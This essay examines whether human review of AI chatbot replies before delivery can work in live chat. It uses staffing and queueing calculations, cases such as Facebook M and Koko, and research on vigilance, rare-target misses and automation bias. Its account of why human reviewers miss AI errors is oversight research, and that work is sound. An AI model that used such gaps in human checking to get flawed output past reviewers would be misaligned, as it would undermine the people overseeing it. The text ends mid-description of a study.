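# Whether human review before delivery is meaningful for real-time conversational AI

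## What it means to review an AI reply before the user sees it

Human review before delivery is a safeguard in which a person reads what an AI system has written and can change or stop it before it reaches the reader. Some laws, contracts and AI companies' usage policies require it, mostly where a wrong answer could damage someone's health, finances or legal position. The practice developed for texts that can be delayed, such as draft letters and newspaper articles. Chatbot messages mostly can't be delayed, because the user waits for each reply and then responds to it. A busy service also sends more replies in a day than any staff could read. It is therefore unclear whether this kind of review changes what users receive or only creates a record of approval.

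### The path of one reply

Suppose a man tells a health-advice chatbot that he has hurt his back and takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks if he can take ibuprofen. Within a few seconds, the model drafts this reply: "Yes, ibuprofen helps with back pain. Take it with food and keep to the dose on the packet." This would be reasonable advice for most adults, but it is bad advice for him because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys.

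Without review, the user reads the AI's draft at once. With review before delivery, the software holds the draft in a queue until a reviewer is free. Suppose the reviewer is a pharmacist. She sees the draft, the user's question and whatever else the service's operator has chosen to show her. She can approve the draft, edit it or stop it. In this case she edits it to tell the user to avoid ibuprofen and to suggest paracetamol, and the software delivers her version. If she had stopped the draft, the user would still be waiting, so the operator has to decide in advance what the user gets instead, perhaps an apology or a nurse who takes over the chat.

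The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a draft in time. If the software holds every draft until someone approves it, nothing reaches a user without a person's action. If the software instead sends the draft after thirty seconds unless someone objects, the pharmacist's screen might look the same, but on a busy evening most replies would go out unread. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) treats this as a difference in kind, and calls a required approval a "gate" and a chance to veto a "switch".

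### Before, during and after

The same distinction separates "human in the loop" from "human on the loop", terms that people often use loosely. A human in the loop must approve each output before it is released. A human on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in on exceptions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends having a human in the loop for separate actions with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may decide too slowly. By that standard, live chat is an awkward fit for in-the-loop review, since the decisions come seconds apart.

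Practitioners seem to expect that human review before delivery will stop being required. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all the participants, who worked in fields such as energy and defence, agreed that a human in the loop is today's default. Many expected a move to humans on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

For a chatbot, a person on the loop can act at two times, one of which is during the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of oversight at a Boston primary care clinic, where 100 patients each had a text chat with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before an appointment. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if they saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress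 caused by the chat or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. The physicians stopped none of the chats. On three occasions a physician made a remark to the patient during the chat or at its end, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

This is close supervision, with one doctor to one patient, but it isn't review before delivery, because the patient read AMIE's mistake about the operation before the doctor corrected it. A supervisor of this kind can stop the next reply or correct the last one, which is often good enough, but only if the user hasn't already acted on what he read. The count of zero stops doesn't show how good the supervisors were at spotting trouble, since it could mean either that the chatbot said nothing dangerous or that the supervisors missed something.

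People can also review replies after delivery. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor found a bad explanation, the student had already read it and moved on. Review after delivery can help only later users, and only if someone uses the findings to change the system. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback first, so it went into the model once, and the tutors never became sure that their work made a difference.

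Many chatbots have no assigned reviewer at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that commercial chat services warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check the replies, which makes the user the overseer. The man with the bad back is poorly placed to check the reply because he asked about something he didn't know.

### Why "publication" fits an article better than a chat

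Review before delivery is also called pre-publication review, a term that suggests an editor checking a finished article before readers see it. The editor has the whole text in front of her, and the check takes little work per reader because it serves everyone who reads the piece.

The user and the system write a conversation together, and each reply shapes the next question. If the man receives the original draft, he will probably ask how many tablets he can take a day. If he receives the pharmacist's version, he may ask whether paracetamol is safe with his other medicines, or mention for the first time that he has a kidney condition. Nobody can review the rest of that conversation in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. AMIE's side of a conversation is also unscripted, because it generates its questions from the diagnoses under consideration and the information still missing.

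Each review serves only one reader, and the reviewer has to judge the reply against the whole conversation so far, since a sentence that is harmless alone may be dangerous given something the user mentioned five messages ago. Any edit has to go into the conversation history that the model reads, or the model will continue as if its original draft had been sent. The conversation also stops during each review, so ten replies mean ten waits, and users of live chat are used to short waits. When computing limits made AMIE slow halfway through the trial, the researchers replaced its underlying model with a faster one, accepting a small expected loss in performance.

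These difficulties apply mainly to live conversation. If a patient writes to a clinic in the evening and expects an answer the next day, the AI's reply is much more like a letter, and reviewing it as an editor would works well.

### A working test of "meaningful"

Nearly everyone who requires human review wants it to be meaningful or effective, and a person's mere presence doesn't make it so. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that writers increasingly use "human in the loop" to imply safety without examining what the human achieves. The title is modelled on "greenwashing". From here on, review before delivery counts as meaningful when all of the following hold:

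1. The reviewer has enough time to examine the reply and enough information to judge it.
2. The reviewer is competent in the subject.
3. The reviewer has the authority to change or stop the reply.
4. The review catches a substantial share of the faulty replies.

Time, information, competence and authority describe the reviewer's position, and other writers have made similar lists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Knowledge matters because if the pharmacist's screen didn't mention lisinopril, the draft would look fine to her, however good she is at her job. For Sterz and colleagues, self-control includes being able to stay focused on the task, and they warn that some oversight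 jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

Review can also be judged by its result, which is whether it catches faults. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It adds that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, the reviewer's ability and the interventions available. Rules tend to specify the reviewer's position rather than the result. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds businesses that build on the company's models, requires a qualified reviewer with authority to change the output, but doesn't specify how many errors the reviewer must catch.

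There is no agreed threshold for a substantial share, and Baum and Laux note that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". Still, it would be odd to call the share substantial if more than half of the faulty replies get through, because most of the users whom the review was meant to protect would then receive exactly what they would have received without it.

Some numbers make the test easier to apply. The invented chatbot will serve as the example service, with three fixed figures: it sends 100,000 replies a day, 1 in 200 of them is faulty, and a reviewer needs 60 seconds to review one. The fault rate is the share of replies that contain a serious error, here 0.5%, or 500 replies a day. The detection rate is the share of faulty replies that a reviewer corrects or stops. If every reply goes through review, then

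faulty replies delivered = replies × fault rate × (1 − detection rate).

At a detection rate of 80%, 100 faulty replies a day would still reach users. At 20%, 400 would.

Suppose the pharmacist works a 40-hour week on this service. At one reply a minute, she reads 2,400 replies, of which about 12 are faulty. Although she has a full minute for each reply, can see the whole conversation, knows her subject and may rewrite anything, she corrects only three of the faulty replies, a detection rate of 25%. She approves the other nine because they are fluent and resemble the thousands of correct replies around them. One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. If all the service's reviewers had the same detection rate, 375 faulty replies would reach users every day.

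The pharmacist examines the reply but misses the problem, so she isn't rubber-stamping, which means approving something without an examination that could have led to a different result. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, an account by the UK's data protection regulator of how employers use automated hiring tools, describes a manager who does rubber-stamp. His training taught him to review every candidate's score, but he only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them.

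Her numbers are invented, but expert readers do miss this much. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, test papers that each contained nine deliberately inserted major errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Short training courses barely helped. The percentage doesn't carry over to chat replies, because a peer reviewer only advises the editor and a flawed research paper is harder to judge. But in both settings, a competent reviewer can miss errors even with the whole finished text to examine.

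The experiment also shows how to measure a detection rate, which can't be calculated from ordinary records. The pharmacist's log for the week would contain 2,397 approvals and three edits whether there had been three faulty replies or thirty. To tell these cases apart, someone has to plant known errors, as Schroter and colleagues did, or have a second person independently check the approved replies.

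Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can also introduce errors, which the detection rate doesn't count. When nearly every reply is correct, even a low rate of such errors can produce many faulty replies. If reviewers spoiled one correct reply in 1,000, the example service would gain about 100 new faults a day, compared with the 125 that reviewers like the pharmacist would remove.

### What else review may be for

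A review can fail this test and still serve another purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists error correction as only one of the roles a human may play. Others include accountability and the dignity of the people affected. Anthropic's policy requires a review and also makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of what the user receives. However many faults the reviewer catches, a user who comes to harm then has someone to complain about, and the licensing body has someone to discipline if the reviewer holds a professional licence.

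Another aim of review is deterrence. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a human in the loop gives people confidence that somebody would bear the consequences of the system's mistakes and so has an incentive to minimise them. This works only if that person can do something about the mistakes, and often she can't do much. The experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) indicate that people working with systems far more capable than themselves have little causal responsibility for the outcome, even when they are formally in the loop.

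Worse, naming a reviewer may make everyone else less accountable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that when policymakers assume oversight works in public agencies, they gain a false sense of security, and the vendors and officials behind an algorithm face less accountability for the harm it does. The same could easily happen with a chatbot. The pharmacist would answer for the nine faulty replies she approved that week, even though it is the company running the service that could lower the fault rate.

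## The time and staff that live review needs

The example service sends 100,000 replies a day, and reviewing them all at 60 seconds each takes 1,667 hours. A reviewer spends perhaps six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing, because people also take breaks, hand over to colleagues and look things up. The service therefore needs about 280 reviewers on shift each day, including weekends. If each works five days a week, it has to employ about 390 people, plus cover for holidays and illness.

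Reviewers spend nearly all of that effort checking correct replies. If one reply in 200 is faulty, a reviewer works for 200 minutes for each faulty reply she sees. If she catches only a quarter of them, as the pharmacist did, the service pays for more than 13 hours of work per fault corrected. At $30 an hour, each correction costs $400, which is cheap for preventing a hospital stay but expensive for fixing an error the user would not have minded.

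Cutting review to ten seconds a reply would reduce the staff needed from 280 people to 46, but reviewers would be approving text they hadn't read. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, or 40 words in ten seconds. Many chatbot replies are longer than that, and reviewers would also need time to read the user's question.

### Peak hours and queues

Averaged over 24 hours, the example service keeps about 69 reviewers busy at any moment. Users don't spread their questions evenly, though. If a tenth of the day's traffic falls in the busiest hour, 10,000 replies need review in that hour, and the number of reviewers they occupy is

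reviewers occupied = arrival rate × review time.

If 10,000 replies arrive each hour at the peak and each takes one minute to review, every hour brings 166.7 hours of review work. At least 167 reviewers must be working at once. With any fewer, the queue grows for as long as the peak lasts.

Even 167 reviewers are too few for prompt service, because replies arrive irregularly. In a quiet minute some reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't save that spare time for the next busy minute. A team with plenty of slack clears a burst of replies quickly, but if everyone is busy nearly all the time, each new burst arrives before the team has finished the last one.

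If a single reviewer needs a minute per reply on average and 30 replies an hour arrive at random, she is busy half the time, and a reply waits one minute on average before she starts on it. The average wait rises to four minutes at 48 replies an hour and to 19 minutes at 57, even though her workload has less than doubled.

For a team, call centres use the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. Let *a* be the number of reviewers occupied, here 166.7, and *c* the number at their desks. Then

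chance that a reply has to wait = W / (S + W)

where W = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. The average wait follows from it:

average wait = chance of waiting × review time / (c − a).

With 170 reviewers, the chance of waiting is 0.72, so the average wait is 0.72 × 60 / 3.33, or about 13 seconds. Other team sizes give these results:

| Reviewers at their desks | Average wait before review begins |
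|---|---|
| 167 | about 3 minutes |
| 168 | 40 seconds |
| 170 | 13 seconds |
| 175 | 3 seconds |
| 180 | 1 second |

These are long-run averages, and a one-hour peak would end before the wait with 167 reviewers reached the full three minutes. The formula also assumes that replies arrive independently, that review times vary widely around the average, that any free reviewer can take the next reply and that no user gives up. The first assumption slightly overstates the queue in live chat, because a user who is waiting for a reply usually doesn't write the next message. Slow review therefore also slows the arrival of new replies to review, which shortens the queue only by making conversations take longer.

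Thirteen reviewers above the minimum almost eliminate the queue, since random bursts tend to even out across a large team. On a big service, the time each review takes is therefore a harder limit than queueing. Even if a reviewer is always free, each reply arrives 60 seconds late, so hiring more reviewers can't remove that delay.

### The same sum for ChatGPT

OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). If each message gets one reply and each reply gets 60 seconds of review, reviewing them all would take 50 million hours a day. At six hours of review per person, that would require 8.3 million reviewers on duty every day, or nearly 12 million employees working five days a week.

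The figure has probably risen since. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and has about 1.2 billion now (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If messages have grown at the same rate as users, there are about 5.1 billion a day, and reviewing the replies would take 14 million people. The total may be higher still, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

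No one proposes that people review every message, so a fairer estimate counts only messages on a subject where mistakes are dangerous, such as health care. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that health care accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. That share of 3 billion messages a day is 150 million, which would occupy about 417,000 reviewers. This is probably an underestimate, because OpenAI also reports billions of health messages a week, and 150 million a day is only about one billion a week.

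Reviewers of health conversations would need medical training, and most would have to work outside normal office hours. In the United States, seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside the usual clinic hours of 8am to 5pm. People turn to the chatbot partly because clinics are closed, and pharmacists and nurses are also hardest to find at those times.

### Reading the conversation so far

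All these sums allow 60 seconds per reply, and that is realistic only if the reviewer has little to read. Take a conversation of ten turns, where a turn is one message from the user plus the reply, together 200 words. If whichever reviewer is free takes the next draft, each turn may bring a new person who has to read everything from the beginning. The first reads 200 words, the second 400 and the tenth 2,000. In total they read

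200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 words.

A reviewer who stays with the conversation reads only the new text each time, 2,000 words in all, which takes her a little over eight minutes at 240 words a minute. At the same speed, a succession of new reviewers who each read the conversation from the start needs 46 minutes in total. The gap widens as the conversation gets longer. Over twenty turns, the new reviewers read 42,000 words and the one who stays reads 4,000.

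If every conversation on the example service looked like the ten-turn one, new reviewers would spend about 7,600 hours a day on reading alone, enough work for nearly 1,300 people instead of 280. An operator could avoid this by showing reviewers only the last few messages, or an AI-written summary of the earlier ones. But if the man with the bad back mentioned lisinopril in his second message and asks about ibuprofen in his ninth, the last few messages won't include the lisinopril. The summary might not either, because a model that overlooked the drug when drafting the reply could easily leave it out again.

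Keeping one reviewer on each conversation is therefore much better, but it arguably means that she is running the conversation and using the AI as a drafting tool, since she reads everything the user writes, remembers what he said earlier and decides every word he sees. If the user takes a minute to read each reply and type the next message, the reviewer is free half the time and can handle two conversations at once. If users take two minutes, she can handle three, although she will sometimes have two drafts waiting at the same time.

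### What a minute's wait does to a conversation

If a user takes a minute per turn, a conversation with ten replies lasts about ten minutes, and spending 60 seconds reviewing each reply doubles that. In *Usability Engineering* (1993), a standard text on interface design, Jakob Nielsen argued that users who wait more than about ten seconds for a computer to respond stop paying attention to the dialogue and want to do something else. This is a rule of thumb that long predates today's chatbots, and people may well be more patient if they know that a pharmacist is reviewing the replies.

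A short delay can improve a chat. *Faster Is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2018) compared a customer-service chatbot that answered instantly with one that paused according to the complexity of the message. Users found the slower one more human and more satisfying. Those pauses lasted only seconds, so the result doesn't show that users would welcome a minute's wait before each of ten replies.

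Delay also disturbs the order of a conversation. Susan Herring's *Interactional Coherence in CMC* (1999) describes how messages in text chat cross, so that an answer often appears after something unrelated. Review before delivery would make this more common. While the pharmacist is checking the draft about ibuprofen, the man may add that he has a kidney condition, or that the pain has spread to his chest. The draft is then out of date. The software can withdraw it and start again, which lengthens the wait, or deliver it and address the new message in the next reply. If the new message is about chest pain, delivering the old draft first could be dangerous.

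Some users won't wait. The man can take the tablet while the reply is in the queue, or ask another chatbot that answers at once. Review protects only the people who are still there when the reply arrives, so a slow service could have an excellent detection rate and still do little to protect its users.

### Facebook's M

Several services have had people review a machine's drafts before delivery, or something close to it, and they show what staffing this takes. In August 2015 Facebook announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app that could suggest a gift, book a restaurant or change a flight. Software handled part of the work, and employees called "M trainers" handled the rest. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that there were "a few dozen" trainers when the service was open to a few hundred people. If that meant 40 trainers and 400 users,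 there was one trainer for every ten users.

Messenger had 700 million users at the time, so at that ratio Facebook would have needed 70 million trainers to offer M to all of them. Fortune (2015) said that having people step in might work for a small test but wouldn't scale. Facebook planned to use the trainers' input to improve the software so that M would need fewer trainers per user, but the number seems not to have fallen nearly far enough. Best Practice AI's *Facebook shuts down its virtual assistant chabot experiment* cites an estimate that M never got beyond 30% automation. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* says M eventually reached about 2,000 users, and Best Practice AI says 10,000, both tiny fractions of Messenger's total. Facebook closed M in January 2018 and, according to Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M*, said it had learned a lot about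 what people expect of an assistant.

Facebook M's trainers were well placed to catch mistakes because they did so much of the work themselves. A trainer who had phoned the airline knew whether a flight could be changed, even if the software had it wrong. But the trainers were operating the service as well as reviewing its output, and Facebook could afford that only for a trial.

### Koko's AI-drafted peer support

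Koko is a mental health service on which ordinary users support each other. CCStartup explains that a person in distress answers some multiple-choice questions on the chat platform Discord and writes a few sentences about the problem, and another user replies anonymously with a short message. In an experiment, Koko let the volunteers who write these replies ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for a draft, which they could edit, send unchanged or reject. Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users* dates the trial to October. The year was 2022, since Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the trial on Twitter in January 2023.

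The trial covered about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. Morris wrote in a thread, reproduced in Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, that recipients rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than those that people wrote alone. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him as saying that response times fell by half, to "well under a minute".

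Koko's service got faster even though a person reviewed every draft, because volunteers would otherwise have written the whole message themselves. A chatbot without review replies within seconds. Koko's format also made review easier, since a volunteer read one short post and sent one short answer, with no history to catch up on. Each message still needed its own volunteer, and Koko could staff this only because it already had unpaid volunteers.

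It is unknown what problems the volunteers caught. They could notice a draft that was cold or missed the point, but most had no clinical training and might not have recognised subtly harmful advice. Ratings don't show what they caught, because a person in distress may like a bad answer. The review speed doesn't show it either, because in well under a minute a volunteer can read a short draft properly or glance at it and press send.

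Koko ended the trial after a few days. Morris told Gizmodo that it "felt kind of sterile". He had also written that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, although Koko maintains that recipients could always see when its bot had assisted. On either account, a machine's message that a volunteer had approved was worth less than one the volunteer had written.

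### Suggested replies in customer service

The same arrangement is routine in some customer-service departments. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 agents at a software company, some of whom had an AI tool that suggested replies during text chats with customers. These agents could use, change or ignore each suggestion. They resolved 15% more problems per hour on average than agents without the tool, and the less experienced agents gained the most.

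These agents had what a reviewer needs because they had followed the conversation from its first message, they usually knew the product, and nothing went to the customer unless they sent it. They could catch a suggestion that misread the problem or contradicted something the customer had said earlier. A new agent would have more trouble catching a fluent but wrong technical instruction, since she was relying on the tool for knowledge she didn't have yet. The study measured productivity and doesn't report what share of bad suggestions agents stopped.

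If agents resolve 15% more problems an hour, the company can handle the same customers with 13% fewer agents. That is a saving, but the department stays roughly the same size, with each agent handling one chat or a few at a time. A company that bought a chatbot to replace most of its agents gets very little of what it wanted if a person must approve every message.

### The broadcast delay

Live radio and television seem to offer a model of live review that needs fewer staff. A phone-in programme typically goes out several seconds late, so one producer can press a button to cut an obscenity before it reaches an audience that may run to millions.

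The broadcast delay works because it falls between the studio and the audience. The presenter and caller talk to each other without delay, which is why stations ask callers to turn their radios down. Listeners at home don't notice the few seconds' delay because they aren't taking part. In a chat with an AI, the user is both caller and audience, so any delay for the audience also delays the conversation. And because every user has a different conversation, reviewers would have to monitor thousands of conversations instead of one broadcast.

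A few seconds are also enough only for faults that someone can recognise instantly. A producer can catch a swear word but would probably miss a wrong drug dose, which sounds like any other number. Her button is also only a veto. The programme goes out if she does nothing, so the button is a switch, not a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. In September 2012, Fox News was showing a car chase in Arizona on a five-second delay when the driver got out and shot himself. The control room didn't cut away in time, and the network blamed human error. The staff were watching a single feed for this kind of event, while a chatbot reviewer with a five-second veto would be watching many conversations for faults that are much harder to see.

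### Services that are small or slow enough

The large numbers above come from large services, but many chatbots are small. Suppose a clinic's chatbot is open for ten hours a day and sends 300 replies, spread evenly. At one minute each, reviewing them takes five hours, so a single reviewer on duty would be busy half the time. By the earlier calculation for a single reviewer, each reply waits an average of one minute before its one-minute review begins. Adding a second reviewer cuts that wait to about four seconds, but each reviewer is then busy only a quarter of the time. A small service can't spread bursts of replies across a large team, so it can keep queues short only by paying reviewers for idle time.

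If users expect an answer by the next morning, the peak hour no longer matters, and a reviewer can take ten minutes over a hard case or ask a colleague. Doctors who check AI-drafted answers to patients' messages work in roughly this way. But the example service would still need 1,667 hours of review a day, however long its users were willing to wait. Slow delivery makes full review practical only if the available staff can handle the total volume.

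Full review is therefore feasible for a service that can pay for the reviewers' hours and whose users will wait as long as a proper review takes. Each conversation must also either be short or have the same reviewer throughout. A legal-aid charity that answers forty questions a day could meet these conditions, as could a company that charges enough for advice to cover a professional's time. A general-purpose chatbot with millions of users can't meet them for all its replies, though it might for a small, well-chosen fraction.

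Competent reviewers also have to be on duty whenever the service is open, which is easy to overlook when planning from daily totals. An operator can close the chat when the pharmacist goes home, but judging by when Americans ask ChatGPT about their health, many users would then take their questions to a chatbot without review.

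## How well people detect errors in AI text that is usually right

Suppose the example service hires all the reviewers it needs and gives them a full minute for every reply. Two numbers then determine how many faults still reach users:

missed-fault rate = fault rate × (1 − detection rate).

If reviewers catch 60% of faulty replies, they stop 300 of the day's 500 and let 200 through. Faulty replies then fall from 0.5% of all replies to 0.5% × 0.4 = 0.2%, or one in 500. If faults occur at random, someone who receives ten replies has about a 2% chance of getting at least one serious error, compared with nearly 5% without review.

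That is a real improvement, and it passes the test of catching more than half the faults. But 60% may be too high, since the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers found only 29% of the errors in their first test paper.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer may miss an error because she can't tell the faulty reply from a correct one, or because she has doubts but doesn't act on them. Signal detection theory separates these two problems.

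Imagine that every reply gives the pharmacist some degree of unease. Faulty replies cause more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, because correct advice about an unfamiliar drug may worry her and a fluent mistake may not. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her threshold, k, is the level of unease at which she objects, measured from the average for correct replies. If unease follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

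detection rate = Φ(d′ − k)

share of correct replies she objects to = Φ(−k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a day's traffic on the example service, this gives:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (k) | Faulty replies caught, of 500 | Correct replies objected to, of 99,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | about 300 | about 4,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | about 150 | about 600 |
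| 3 | 2.5 | about 350 | about 600 |

The first row uses the 60% detection rate assumed above. More than nine in ten of those reviewers' objections are to correct replies, and each one delays a user and may replace good advice with worse. A manager who saw this would probably ask the reviewers to object less often. The second row shows that if they did, most of the needless objections would disappear, but they would also catch only half as many errors. The third row shows the benefit of higher sensitivity, which the operator might achieve by displaying the user's list of medicines next to the draft.

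When faults are rare, a high threshold for objecting can be sensible. Suppose the pharmacist notices something that is 20 times as common in faulty replies as in correct ones. Since there are 199 correct replies for every faulty one, the odds that this reply is faulty are only 20 to 199, or about a 1 in 11 chance. Objecting is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least about ten times as much damage as a needless objection. If one reply in 1,000 were faulty, a missed fault would have to do about fifty times as much damage.

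### Long watches

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second. Around 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a button. Performance dropped by roughly 10 to 15% after the first half-hour, and the air force shortened its radar shifts.

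A double jump is easy to see, so the watchers missed some because their attention lapsed, not because they didn't know what to look for. About one movement in 150 was a double jump, which is close to the rate of faults in the example service. Reviewing replies is less monotonous than watching a dial, which should help. But a reviewer who reads one reply a minute sees fewer than two faulty replies in six hours, while Mackworth's watchers had 24 double jumps an hour to keep them alert. If reviewers' detection rate fell from 60% by the same proportion as the watchers' did, it would be between 51% and 54%, and another 30 to 45 faulty replies a day would get through.

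### Rare faults

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even in short sessions. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for particular objects in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

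Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports an experiment in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where it was common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%, and the example service's fault rate is similarly low.

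The rate of one fault in 200 also covers all kinds of fault combined. A specific fault, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone on lisinopril, may turn up only once in tens of thousands of replies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened baggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Screening baggage in a game differs from checking medical advice, but a reviewer could plausibly catch most common faults and still miss most rare ones.

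Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Early researchers attributed the misses to a shift in threshold, with searchers becoming more willing to answer "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare, which would make this partly the same problem as Mackworth's. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of the misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they could change their last answer.

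All of this evidence comes from pictures. A reviewer of text has to judge whether a sentence is true for a particular user, and an error may have no visible sign. The *BMJ* test papers contained nine errors each and reviewers still missed most of them, so errors in text are hard to detect even when they aren't rare. Rarity adds to that difficulty.

### Trust in the machine's answer

Unlike Mackworth's dial, an AI draft suggests an answer. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested the effect of suggestions in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them. In a passage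 that *Black Box Warning* quotes, Skitka and colleagues argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

Reviewers can miss errors because their attention is divided, as well as through laziness. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Goddard and colleagues later published a systematic review of software that advises doctors. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises its conclusion as a warning that excessive reliance can lead people to adopt incorrect judgements. In live chat, having each reviewer handle two or three conversations at once is much cheaper, but it also creates the conditions that produce complacency.

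In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

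Those gaps overstate the harm somewhat, since good suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. Yet ten correct answers were enough to establish the trust, and a reviewer on the example service would see about 200 correct replies for each faulty one.

Professionals sometimes do much better. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians rejected a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in three-quarters of cases, although 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. They did better possibly because they could check the diagnosis against a heart tracing, whereas a chat reviewer often has only the draft, the conversation and her own knowledge.

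### When a better AI makes a worse reviewer

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so its faults are rarer and its reviewers trust it more. Both effects should lower the detection rate. Whether users end up worse off depends on which falls faster, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Faulty replies a day | Detection rate | Faulty replies delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 500 | 60% | 200 |
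| Much better | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Slightly better | 400 | 40% | 240 |

Reviewers catch half as large a share of the faults with the much better model, but users receive 65% fewer faults. With the slightly better model, users receive 20% more faults.

The second outcome is plausible because a model may improve by no longer making its most obvious mistakes. Suppose the new model avoids 100 blunders a day that reviewers would have caught anyway. Reviewers still catch 200 of the remaining 400 faults, so the detection rate drops to 50% and users receive 200 faulty replies, as many as before. If seeing fewer blunders also makes reviewers less careful and they catch only 160, users receive 240.

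Total harm rises only if the new detection rate is below

1 − 200 / (new number of faulty replies).

Users are no worse off if reviewers catch at least 50% of 400 faulty replies a day, or 20% of 250. Once the model produces fewer than 200 a day, users are better off even if reviewers catch none. The risk is therefore greatest when the model improves only slightly, especially if the improvement makes it look more reliable than it is.

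A large improvement creates a different problem because review then achieves very little for its cost. With the much better model, reviewers still work 1,667 hours a day but stop only 30 faults, so each correction takes nearly 56 hours. An operator would have good reason to spend that money elsewhere.

### Tests with language models

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can tell when a language model is wrong. In their first study, 192 people answered four hard two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned a model they knew was usually right, and gave a final answer. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

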